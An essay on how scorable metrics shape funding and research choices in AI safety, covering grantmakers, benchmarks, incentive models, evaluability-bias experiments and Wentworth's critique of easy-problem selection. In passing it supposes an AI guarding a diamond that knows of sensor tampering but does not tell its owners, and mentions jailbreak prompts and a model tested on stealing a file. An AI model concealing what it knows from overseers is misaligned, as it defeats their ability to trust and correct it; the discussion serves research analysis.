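# Legible metrics and the pull toward measurable AI safety work

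## Scores, hard-to-score work, and the terms of the dispute

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Many people in the field care most about catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Some of their work produces numbers, as when a team reports that a new training method cut a model's rate of harmful answers from 8% to 2%, or that it published four papers last year. Other work, such as advising a government on how to inspect data centres, rarely produces a number that helps show whether it succeeded.

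Critics inside the field argue that scores draw money and talent toward narrow technical fixes, leaving too little for work on institutions and public understanding. Defenders answer that a good score shows that people can make progress on a problem, and that regular scoring stops researchers from fooling themselves.

### Who pays for the work and who hires for it

The technical side of the field includes alignment, which the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) describes as making sure that AI acts as people intend. It also includes interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and testing models for dangerous abilities. The non-technical side covers policy, law, advocacy and forecasting. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the technical side at about 600 full-time workers and the non-technical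 side at about 500.

Those figures are rough, intuitive guesses that their compiler made after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and each organisation's visible output. This method will tend to miss people whose work is hard to see in public. The analysis lists 50 technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI itself reports that it has recruited more than 100, though some of the gap may reflect later hiring.

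Private philanthropy is the largest source of grants. The mid-2026 *AI safety funder bulletin*, a table of best guesses from public information, lists Coefficient Giving at about $400 million in AI safety grants in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million in 2025 and may direct $350 million in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation made no AI safety grants in 2025 and may give $250 million in 2026. On these figures, Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the total in both years, so how it judges work matters a great deal.

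In a May 2026 recruitment post titled *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker described the organization's grants. Some fund proposals submitted through open calls, and others renew earlier grants, with a preference for expanding the best performers. Increasingly, staff first identify a gap and then look for a founder to fill it, which takes far more staff time per dollar. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. People with that much to give away and so few colleagues have an obvious reason to value signals they can read quickly, although the move toward gap-filling suggests that Coefficient Giving is willing to spend time where such signals are missing.

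Governments give grants and hire researchers too. AISI's Alignment Project has over £27 million for some 60 research projects, according to the UK government, and a single grant can reach £1 million. AI companies employ safety teams and fund outside research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, partly to support conceptual approaches that researchers can pursue outside the large companies. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits on the company's model-training service.

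Training programmes decide who gets a first job in the field. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers.

### Evaluations, benchmarks and paper counts

A metric is a number that people use to judge work. In AI safety most metrics come from evaluations, benchmarks or counts of papers.

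An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. For example, testers might put a model inside a copy of a company's network, tell it to steal a file, and record how far it gets. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes as able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. People need an evaluation to find out whether such a claim is true and how often the model succeeds.

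A benchmark is more standardised. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a set of test data and a scoring method that together represent a task or ability, and that a research community shares to compare models. A well-known example is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests on which developers still compete. The paper cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on it. Under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks will also help officials decide which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", a label that gives the developer extra legal duties.

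Paper counts are used to assess people and organisations, much as benchmarks are used to assess models. In a mid-2026 call for applicants, MATS advertised more than 200 papers by its participants and over 12,300 citations of their work. An earlier call, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, gave the programme an h-index of 37, meaning that 37 of its papers had at least 37 citations each. Both calls also reported that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security, so papers are only part of how the programme presents itself.

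An internal study shows how such counts can feed back into decisions about people. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* calls publications "the most downstream outcome we can measure" and, a few lines later, "a narrow outcome". For the 2026 cohort, language models graded applicants to the empirical research track against written rubrics, and a formula combined the grades:

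composite score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The roughly 600 applicants with the highest scores went on to the next stage, where mentors ranked them. In the study's analysis of past applications, a grade for the applicant's earlier publication record contributed most to predicting whether a fellow in the two most recent cohorts would publish. The study recommends keeping a similar grade for the next round. Selecting applicants this way will probably produce more papers, whether or not papers lower the risk.

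The same study also shows that publication counts can mislead. In one cohort, 37 of 46 fellows had published, compared with 12 of 87 in the latest cohort, who had had only about six months to do so. Not all programmes screen on publications, and Larkin (2026) reports in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* that most of the routes into the field on the map do not ask for earlier machine-learning publications.

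### Institutional and epistemic work

Institutional work tries to improve how governments, companies and other bodies make and enforce decisions about AI. One example is verifying agreements. If two states agreed to limit the training of very large models, each would want to check that the other was complying without revealing its own military or commercial secrets to inspectors. Someone has to design a method that both would accept. The grantmaker at Coefficient Giving lists this among dozens of projects the organisation wants people to start.

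Support for whistleblowers is another example. An employee who believes that an AI company is hiding a danger needs legal advice and a safe person to tell. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists five people at the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which exists to provide this support. Funders do pay for institutional work. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, offered grants, typically of $200,000 to $2 million a year, for policy, law, international coordination and related subjects.

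Epistemic work tries to help people and organisations form more accurate beliefs, through forecasting, public explanation, reasoning tools or conceptual research. Epoch AI, a research group, forecasts how fast AI systems will improve, which matters to an official deciding whether a new rule can wait three years. In conceptual research, a philosopher might try to work out what it would take for an AI system to reason well about ethics, before anyone relies on one for ethical advice.

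These kinds of work overlap with technical research. Verification, for example, may require new computer hardware. Some epistemic work can also be scored eventually, since anyone can check a forecast once its date arrives, but a funder in 2026 has very little basis for judging a forecast about 2040.

### Legible, measurable and tractable

The term "legible" comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, whose book *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how governments reshaped societies so that officials could read them. Scott illustrates the idea in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) with a small road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road because it leads to Guilford, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. These names tell local people what they need to know, but an ambulance dispatcher would have to ask which of several Durham Roads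 a caller means, so the state calls it Route 77. Because residents and dispatchers need different names for the same road, a claim that something is legible needs to specify for whom.

Scott's larger example is forestry. In the eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much revenue a forest would yield, so foresters estimated its timber and ignored the fodder, fruit, medicinal bark and wildlife. They then planted new forests to suit the estimate, with trees of a single species and the same age in straight rows. For nearly a century these forests gave steady yields at low cost. But the new trees depended on soil that the old forest had built up, and when they had exhausted it, growth declined and disease and storms did more damage. Foresters elsewhere had copied the method because it worked well for so long.

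Critics of metrics in AI safety like this story, but Scott's essay also contains points that favor metrics. He notes that an outsider who cannot read a community depends on a local guide, who may manipulate the outsider. A funder without metrics is in much the same position with researchers who ask for money. In a reply to Scott, the economist Brad DeLong argued that a state must be able to see people to protect them from local disorder.

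In AI safety, a problem or result is legible to an audience when that audience can see and understand it. The audience varies by writer. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai means company leaders and policymakers. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that 38% of alumni credited the programme with "legible career capital", meaning legible to employers.

Work is measurable when people can soon observe progress on it and score that progress in a way others would agree on. Work is tractable when more effort would produce progress on the goal itself, whether or not anyone can measure that progress. Work that is legible to funders is often also measurable, and people hope that measurable work is tractable, but each property can occur without the others.

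Suppose a company collects 500 known jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, and trains the model to refuse exactly those. The number of successful prompts falls from 500 to zero within a week, and nobody can dispute the count. This work is measurable but of little use, because an attacker who rewords one of the prompts may still get through.

Support for whistleblowers is plausibly tractable but hard to measure. More hours of legal advice allow more employees to report a danger without ruining their careers. But the cases are confidential, and a company that behaves better because its staff might talk leaves no record of the harm it avoided. So anyone who calls this work tractable has to argue from how it works and from experience in other industries.

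Corrigibility raises problems that are legible to researchers but not to most leaders. A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off, which may sound like a solution to a chief executive. Alignment specialists also worry that whoever holds the power to correct it may have poor judgement or bad aims. Wei Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025) lists corrigibility among the subjects that may need further explanation to funders, company leaders and policymakers. He doubts that even a very large effort would make them understand all of these subjects.

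Finally, detecting AI-written text would be measurable but not tractable if a model's prose matched human prose exactly in its statistics. Researchers could still score a detector in minutes by giving it a thousand passages of each kind and counting its mistakes. But no detector could beat the 50% accuracy of guessing, because nothing in the text would distinguish the two sources.

### The streetlight effect and Goodhart's law

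In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth argues that most alignment researchers work where results come easily. He opens with an old joke in which a policeman helps a drunk man look for his keys under a streetlight. After a few minutes the policeman asks whether the man is sure he dropped them there. The man says no, he lost them in the park, but the light is better here. The joke illustrates the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where it is easy to look instead of where the thing is likely to be.

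The joke works only because the man knows his keys are in the park. Someone who had no idea where the keys were would do well to search the lit pavement first, because searching there is easy and would turn up the keys if they were there. Whether AI safety researchers resemble the man therefore depends on how much they know about where the solutions lie, and on whether anyone can make progress on work that is hard to score.

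Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to track its goal less well once people aim at the measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. In an example from Scott's essay, the French state began in the 1790s to tax houses by the number of their windows and doors. An assessor could count these from outside, and the number rose almost in step with the size of the house. Peasants responded by building and altering their houses to have as few openings as possible. The count became a poorer guide to size, and the dark, airless houses harmed the health of country people for more than a century.

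The number of windows was a proxy, something people measure because they cannot measure their goal directly. Researchers studying catastrophic risk from AI have to use proxies because nobody can run repeated trials of a catastrophe. Interpretability researchers have begun to deliberately choose proxy tasks, which are objective tests that give them feedback and are meant to track progress toward a stated larger goal. For example, one team can train a secret into a model while another team tries to discover it using tools for reading the model's internals.

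A test can also fail without anyone optimizing for it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure, and Eriksson and colleagues list problems with it among the recurring flaws of AI benchmarks. A multiple-choice ethics exam, for example, may show that a model can pick the answer people expect but reveal little about what it will do when managing someone's bank account. The French window count started with good construct validity and lost it as builders adapted, but a poorly designed benchmark may lack it from the start.

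### The critics' argument in four premises

Critics put their case in different ways, but most versions rest on the same four claims.

1. Those who allocate money and jobs reward what can be scored.
2. Effort then moves away from what cannot be scored.
3. The scores capture only part of what lowers catastrophic risk.
4. The work displaced is worth more at the margin than the work that replaces it.

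If all four are true, the field would lower the risk further by moving some money and people back toward work that is hard to score.

Premise 1 allows funders to support other kinds of work too. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a 2026 grant to Resolution, whose work includes alignment theory. Resolution contrasts such theory with "empirical metric climbing", so the grant counts against a crude version of the premise in which funders pay only for benchmark gains. The grant is compatible with a milder version, because other mathematicians can check a proof, which makes some theory more measurable than it looks. The grant's conditions also include things a funder can count, since $52 million of the total depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs.

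Premise 2 requires a comparison between the funding that hard-to-score work receives and what it would have received if nobody had looked at scores. A critic has to show that it receives less. Total funding is growing so fast that this could be true even if hard-to-score work received more money every year, so a rise in absolute spending does not refute the claim. Premise 3 is close to a truism on its own, since no test captures everything. It supports the argument only if the part that the scores miss is large, or if people can raise the scores without lowering the risk.

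The main reply attacks premise 4. "At the margin" refers to what the next dollar or the next hire would achieve, as opposed to the average value of everything done so far. A common way of estimating this multiplies three quantities:

value of an extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

In this formula, importance is how much solving the whole problem would reduce the risk. Tractability is the share of the problem that a 1% increase in effort would solve. A problem is neglected when it receives little effort relative to its importance, and the formula measures this by the percentage that one more dollar would add to the effort.

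Suppose agreement verification and benchmark-driven research are equally important, and people spend $10 million a year on the first and $100 million on the second. (Both sums are invented.) An extra $100,000 would increase the effort on verification by 1% and on benchmark research by 0.1%. The money would do more good in verification unless verification is less than a tenth as tractable. Critics tend to stress the difference in neglectedness. Defenders reply that the difference in tractability may well be that large, because years without visible progress are a sign that effort achieves little, and because researchers who get no feedback can spend those years on a mistake without noticing.

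## How rewarding what can be measured moves effort

Premise 2 of the critics' argument is that effort moves away from work that nobody can score. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents economists' standard model of how this happens, in which an employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. The paper begins with a dispute over paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test, and preferred a fixed salary. In earlier models, the worker usually had a single task, so a reward could only change how hard the person worked. With two tasks, the reward also changes how the worker divides attention between them.

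The paper is not about AI, and few safety researchers earn a bonus for each benchmark point. Their reward for a good score is more likely to be a renewed grant, a job offer or a place on a fellowship. The paper's logic still applies as long as researchers expect scores to affect those decisions.

### A researcher with two tasks

Suppose a researcher divides her effort between building a benchmark, which her funder can score, and advising a regulator, which it cannot. Call the scored effort a and the unscored effort b. She cares about both tasks and values each unit of either at m = 1, even if nobody pays her extra for it. The funder adds a reward of w for each unit of a. Her effort also has a cost:

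cost of effort = (a² + b²)/2 + g·a·b

The first part means that each task becomes more tiring the more of it she does. The number g measures how much the tasks get in each other's way. If g is positive, work on one makes further work on the other more costly, perhaps because both have to fit into the same week. She chooses a and b to make the following as large as possible:

(m + w)·a + m·b − cost of effort

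She keeps adding effort to each task until the next unit costs her as much as it brings in. For the benchmark that point comes when a + g·b = 1 + w, and for the advice when b + g·a = 1. Solving the two equations gives:

a = (1 + w − g) / (1 − g²)

b = (1 − g − g·w) / (1 − g²)

The table shows the results for g = 0.5. The last three columns give the total value of her work, in units of a, under different assumptions about how much a unit of b is worth. All the numbers are illustrative.

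| Reward w | Scored effort a | Unscored effort b | Total if b is worth 1 | Total if b is worth 2 | Total if b is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With a reward of 1, the researcher does more work in total than she did without one, and she has stopped advising the regulator. She still values each unit of advice at 1, but the benchmark now takes up so much of her energy that advising no longer seems worth the effort.

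Whether the funder should mind depends on how much a replaces each unit of b. Each unit of b that she gives up comes with 1/g extra units of a, or two units when g = 0.5. So, ignoring the burden of her effort, the reward lowers the total value of her work if a unit of b is worth more than two units of a. This holds until b reaches zero, after which a bigger reward can't reduce it further. Showing that advice is one and a half times as valuable as benchmark work is therefore not enough to show that this reward does harm.

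The threshold falls as g rises. At g = 1, the burden on the researcher depends only on her total effort, as it would if she found an hour of either task equally tiring and could switch freely between them. Then a tiny reward is enough for her to put all her effort into the benchmark, and the funder loses if advice is even slightly more valuable than the benchmark.

### When the tasks do not compete

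If g = 0, the pull disappears, because the formula gives b = 1 whatever the reward and only a changes. A safety organisation might come close to this if its engineers build benchmarks, its lawyers draft rules for reporting accidents, and the two teams have separate budgets. The engineers could not draft the rules, so a prize for good benchmarks does not take anyone away from the drafting. If the teams share a budget, the director can respond to the prize by hiring another engineer instead of another lawyer, and the tasks compete again.

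If g is below 0, work on one task makes the other easier, so rewarding the measured task increases effort on both. With g = −0.5, the researcher supplies 2 units of each task when there is no reward. A reward of 1 raises a to 3.33 and b to 2.67. For example, someone who spends months testing whether models can break into computer networks might come to know the subject so well that briefing a minister takes her an afternoon, whereas a newcomer would need weeks of reading. Paying for the tests would then produce more briefings as well.

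People who defend technical work sometimes point to a different kind of link, in which the results of two tasks are more useful together. A benchmark for dangerous abilities is more valuable if a law obliges companies to act on the results, and the law is more valuable if it can refer to a sound benchmark. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that such links do not have the same effect on the best reward, which depends on whether doing one task makes the other easier for the worker. If the same few people build the benchmark and draft the law, and both jobs take time from their evenings, a reward for the benchmark still draws them away from the draft.

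For a single researcher with limited hours, g is probably positive more often than not. Rewards can also change which researchers get hired and stay in the field, even if no one changes what she does.

### Weak rewards and separate jobs

Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how large the reward should be when the second task is impossible to measure. With the cost function above, and as long as the worker does some of both tasks, their formula becomes:

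best w = (B₁ − g·B₂) / (1 + r·σ²·(1 − g²))

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of scored work, B₂ is the same for unscored work, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the amount of random noise in the score. The best reward reaches zero when B₂ equals B₁/g, the same threshold as before. When B₂ is larger, the formula gives a penalty on scored work. A penalty would achieve little if workers could escape it by deliberately scoring badly, so in practice the best choice may be no reward.

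Noise appears only in the formula's denominator. A more precise test therefore justifies a larger reward only if some reward was justified to begin with. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that nobody can work out the right incentive for a task by studying that task alone. A funder deciding how much weight to give a benchmark has to ask what else the same people would be doing.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's first recommendation is to use weak incentives, and in some cases a fixed wage. They illustrate it with home renovation, where delays are common and miserable for the homeowner, yet contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. In the model, a builder with such a bonus would spend less time on courtesy, helpful advice and attention to detail, which the homeowner values but cannot easily measure. If the job is worthless without those things, the best contract pays a fixed sum. Commercial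 construction contracts often do reward punctuality, and they attribute this to commercial buyers' greater ability to specify and check quality.

A fixed wage works only if people will do some of the job without a bonus, as the model assumes. This seems a fair assumption about someone who entered AI safety out of worry about catastrophe. It is weaker for someone who mainly wants a publication record that will get her the next job, and her current funder cannot remove that incentive alone.

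An employer can also limit competing activities. In the model, these limits are most useful when good work is hard to reward directly, which may be one reason bureaucracies have so many rules. A funder that pays someone to advise a regulator could ask her not to take on paid benchmark projects during the grant.

The third recommendation is to give hard-to-measure and easy-to-measure tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom imagine two identical workers who can divide many small tasks between them. The best arrangement gives one worker the hardest-to-measure tasks, with weaker rewards and a lighter load, and the other the easiest-to-measure tasks, with stronger rewards and a heavier load. In AI safety, a funder could judge one team on its test results and give another a fixed multi-year grant to work on verifying international agreements.

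Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that this exaggerates how freely an employer can sort tasks. Some tasks cannot be separated. For example, a person building a test for deception has to think hard about what deception is and whether the test captures it. That thinking may never show up in a score, but it can't be assigned to a different department. Separation also requires someone to accept the unscored job. In the model, the employer can adjust the fixed wage until the worker agrees. If benchmark work leads to publications that other employers value, a funder may have to pay more for work that doesn't.

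Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence comes from ordinary businesses. They cite research on electronics manufacturers, which tended to employ their own sales staff instead of independent agents when each person's sales were hard to measure. In fast food, franchise owners paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus. Both patterns fit the theory, but they concern the contracts that firms choose and don't measure how much effort would have moved under different ones.

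### How evaluators weigh what they can read

So far the funder has known what unscored work is worth, but real evaluators may undervalue it without noticing, because its value is hard to judge. Hsee (1998) found a similar pattern with dinnerware. People who saw one set at a time judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets together preferred the larger one. Anyone can tell that a broken plate is bad, but few people know how many pieces a set should have.

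In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014) tested whether donors do something similar. They define the bias as weighting an attribute by how easy it is to evaluate, when other criteria would seem more relevant on reflection. They compared cost-effectiveness (the good a charity does per dollar) with overhead (the share of donations it spends on administration).

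In their first study, 94 Americans recruited online read about imaginary charities. For every $1,000 donated, Charity A spent $600 on administration and saved five lives with the rest. Charity B spent $50 on administration and saved two lives. Some participants saw only A, some saw only B, and some saw both. They then said how much they would hypothetically give, up to $500 in total.

*Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?* (Spiteri, 2022) repeated the study with 250 people in the UK and added a version about saving animals. Participants could allocate up to £100. Their choices were also hypothetical, although Spiteri promised to pass 5% of the stated amounts to real charities.

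| Study | Charity | Average gift when judged alone | Average gift when judged side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caviola and colleagues | A: 60% overhead, 5 lives | $156 | $310 |
| Caviola and colleagues | B: 5% overhead, 2 lives | $254 | $102 |
| Spiteri, human lives | A: 60% overhead, 5 lives | £65 | £65 |
| Spiteri, human lives | B: 5% overhead, 2 lives | £79 | £35 |
| Spiteri, animal lives | A: 60% overhead, 5 lives | £48 | £59 |
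| Spiteri, animal lives | B: 5% overhead, 2 lives | £62 | £41 |

In every version, the less effective charity did better when people saw it alone and worse when they saw both charities. People who saw both had to split one budget between the two, so the gap between A and B is more informative than the amount each received.

The replication is weaker than it first looks. For human lives, Spiteri reports a p-value of .045 for the gap between the charities when people judged each one on its own. (A p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference.) That figure fits a one-tailed test, which counts only gaps in the predicted direction. The more usual two-tailed test would give about .09, above the conventional cut-off of .05. The evidence that preferences changed when people judged the charities side by side is much stronger. For animals, the individual comparisons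 were weaker still. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists Spiteri's study as the only replication and rates it successful.

Li and Hsee (2019) argue in *Beyond preference reversal* that in most experiments of this type, a reversal cannot show which attribute changed in importance, because the options differ in two ways at once. Lives saved may have counted for more in the comparison, or overhead for less, or both.

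The second study by Caviola and colleagues, with 201 participants, partly answers this. It included two charities with 5% overhead, one that saved five lives and one that saved two. People who saw only one charity offered $284 if it saved five lives and $316 if it saved two, a difference well within chance. People who saw both offered $358 to the five-life charity and $60 to the two-life charity. Since overhead was the same, the change must have come from the number of lives. But overhead also mattered to people who could compare. When they saw the same two-life charity alongside one that saved five lives with 90% overhead, they offered the five-life charity only $241. Donors may dislike overhead for its own sake or take it as a sign of waste.

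Their fourth study suggests one reason why some numbers are easier to judge. Participants offered an average of $287 to a charity that saved "2 lives" and $224 to one that saved 2 of every 10 people at risk. The second description includes a scale, and two out of ten looks poor. Many benchmark scores are percentages, which makes them easier to judge in the same way. A funder can see that 90% is close to the top without knowing whether a model with that score is any less likely to cause a disaster.

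### From donors to grantmakers

Ordinary donors answering a short online survey are a poor stand-in for someone whose job is to give away $30 million a year. *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022) tested a closer match, 191 US federal officials whose work involved evidence about government programmes. Each official read about six hypothetical programmes and stated the highest cost at which each would be worth funding. Toma and Bell varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it changed the final outcome or only an intermediate step such as clicks on an advertisement.

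Officials valued a programme with ten times the impact only about twice as much, an elasticity of 0.33. A sample of 500 members of the public valued it about 1.6 times as much, an elasticity of 0.21. The officials came closer than the public to valuing programmes in proportion to their impact, but were still far from it. They responded most to how long effects lasted, which Toma and Bell suggest may be because days and years are easy to grasp.

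When officials saw two versions of a programme side by side, the elasticity rose by 0.26, so that they valued a programme with ten times the impact nearly four times as much. A calculator that showed the annual cost per person helped raised the elasticity by 0.20. Neither aid changed officials' preferences, so at least part of the problem was that the judgement was difficult.

Only 13% of the officials whom Toma and Bell invited completed the survey. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* adds that evaluation staff had picked many of the participants, who may have paid more attention to impact than their colleagues. The answers were also quick first impressions, given without political pressure. Officials who knew the type of programme well were more responsive to impact, but those who reported experience with evaluation were not. Using a decision aid once did not improve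 later decisions made without it.

Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), a blog post on a paper by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes an experiment with baseball card traders. Inexperienced traders who saw one package at a time would pay more for ten valuable cards than for the same ten plus three cheaper ones. Experienced traders made the same mistake to a lesser degree. Together with the officials' results, this suggests that expert grantmakers have a milder form of the bias. None of these experiments tested AI safety grantmakers, who can question applicants and consult specialists before deciding.

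Another difference, which may matter more than expertise, is that the attribute people neglected in the charity studies was a number measuring what the charity existed to achieve. A grantmaker comparing a benchmark project with a plan to protect whistleblowers has no such number for either. Comparing the proposals side by side cannot show how much each would lower the risk of catastrophe, and Toma and Bell's calculator would have no inputs.

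Comparing options side by side can even make matters worse, because, as Sunstein warns, people may then give some attributes too much weight. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) gives the example of a computer seller who advertises a screen with 1.073 billion colour combinations against a rival's 16.7 million, which draws attention away from a battery that lasts six hours against the rival's eight. An open call for proposals could have the same effect if one team promises a 12-point gain on a safety benchmark and another promises seven. That obvious difference may distract reviewers from asking whether either gain would make an accident less likely.

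## The charge that alignment researchers work where results come easily

Rewards for scores also affect who stays in a field. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who favours theory, builds much of *The Field of AI Alignment* on this idea. He published the essay in December 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post their work. He uses a "selection model" and a "flinching away" model to explain what he sees as the field's preference for easy problems.

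### Alice leaves and Bob stays

Wentworth imagines two graduates, Alice and Bob, who enter the field through a fellowship or a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond while the diamond's owners watch through a camera. If a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the picture will look normal, but the system may know the diamond is gone. The owners want a training method that makes the system tell them.

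After a few months Alice understands why this is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a human judge find the truth. He has some small results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has done nothing to solve any problem that matters for survival. But it is very hard to measure whether he has, and he is visibly producing something.

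The effect could be strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 50 newcomers start on a hard problem and 50 on an easier one. After a year, 5 of the first group and 40 of the second have results, and only those 45 stay. The hard problem's share of researchers has fallen from a half to a ninth, even though nobody changed topic to please a funder.

This loss is harmful only if the people who left would have achieved something later. The funders have chosen well if the remaining five are the ones with a promising approach. But if good approaches usually take five years to produce anything, those five people may just have found something minor to publish. The essay contains no data on how well early output predicts later success.

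Alice's next job, in technical governance, also complicates the critics' wider argument, because that field includes work that is hard to score, such as designing ways to verify agreements. So the pressure that drives people away from hard technical problems may lead some of them into institutional work.

### A simulation of careless laboratories

In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath simulated a similar process. In their model, 100 laboratories test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Each lab puts a level of effort from 1 to 100 into its studies. More effort makes a lab less likely to mistake a false hypothesis for a true one, but the lab runs fewer studies. Labs earn credit mainly by publishing positive results. As old labs close, new ones copy the methods of labs that have earned a lot of credit, with small random changes.

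The model uses two equations:

false-positive rate = W / (1 + (1 − W)·e)

new studies per round = 1 − 0.2·log₁₀(e)

Here e is effort and W is the chance that a lab detects a true hypothesis. The table shows what the equations imply when W is 0.8, ignoring replications.

| Effort e | Studies per round | False-positive rate | Positive results per round | Share of positive results that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
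| 75 | 0.62 | 5% | 0.08 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 27% | 0.26 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 67% | 0.68 | 88% |

The least careful lab in the table publishes nearly nine times as many positive results as the most careful one. When Smaldino and McElreath let effort evolve, it fell towards the minimum, and most published findings were false. They then let labs repeat each other's studies and heavily penalized any lab whose finding failed to replicate. This slowed the decline but did not stop it, even when half of all studies were replications.

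No lab in the simulation cheats or decides to lower its standards. Smaldino and McElreath also reviewed sixty years of behavioural science and found that the average study had only about a 24% chance of detecting a small effect. That figure had not improved, even though statisticians had repeatedly warned about the problem.

The simulation supports Wentworth's view that rewards for output can reshape a field of honest people, but it models a different failure. Its careless labs publish false findings, whereas everything Bob publishes about debate may be true and still be useless for controlling a superhuman system. The simulated labs also cannot choose between easy and important topics, because they all draw hypotheses from the same pool.

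Smaldino and McElreath also know which hypotheses are true, because they wrote the program. Nobody knows with the same certainty which work is relevant to catastrophe. Another team can repeat Bob's experiment and confirm his result, but this will not show whether debate would work on a system nobody has built yet. If selection does favour irrelevant work, replication will not correct it.

The two models also differ in how their effects spread. The simulation depends on new labs copying successful ones, while the story of Alice and Bob only requires Alice to leave. The parallel would be closer if Bob went on to train newcomers who worked on problems like his, as fellowship mentors often do.

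### Turning back from a blank wall

Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because he sees newcomers drift towards easy problems before any funder has judged them. His example is Carol, who has just started on ELK. She notices that tampering with the sensors could hide a failure, so engineers couldn't improve the system in the usual way, by watching it fail and fixing the fault. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without accurate sensor feedback, but when she sees no starting point in the first few seconds, she goes back to something easier.

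Wentworth describes Carol's turn to easier problems as a reflex that she justifies afterwards. She may add a simplifying assumption and say the problem would be impossible without it. She may say an easier version is still useful, or that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problems. Most often she doesn't ask whether her work helps, because the people around her treat it as useful. If someone argues her out of one reason, Wentworth expects her to find another.

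The two models imply different remedies. A long grant with no targets, like the fixed wage that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend for some jobs, would give Alice more time, but it would do little for Carol, who turned back before anyone asked her for results.

Wentworth's evidence for the reflex is mostly his own experience of newcomers. He also mentions a workshop on the puzzle game Baba Is You, where participants tried to work out a whole level in advance. By his second-hand account, they very reliably added a convenient assumption and claimed the level was impossible without it. Those players were certainly wrong, because every level of a puzzle game has a solution, but Carol might be right that her problem has no solution without the assumption.

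Good problem-solvers also simplify problems. The mathematician George Pólya, in *How to Solve It* (1945), advised readers who were stuck to try an easier related problem first. Carol's first step would look the same whether she was following Pólya or avoiding the difficulty, so a better test is whether she later returns to the harder version. Wentworth's model is hard to test in any other way, because he counts any reason she gives as a rationalisation. One reader on LessWrong dismissed this part of the essay as "armchair psychologizing".

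A reviewer writing about a year later found the essay's flinching model insightful but questioned its starting point. The reviewer thinks people with well-developed taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without working backwards from the final problem. On that view, Carol's easier problem might be a good choice even if she picked it for a bad reason.

### Theories that suit company leaders

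Wentworth applies his selection model to AI companies through a hypothetical chief executive called Sam. Sam wants to win the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, and he needs a safety strategy. He may want one for political cover, or he may be sincerely worried but prone to wishful thinking. He consults two thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer's theory implies that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Paul's theory, if Sam reads it generously, sometimes allows racing. Sam adopts Paul's theory, and the version that spreads through the company is more favorable to racing than anything Paul believes.

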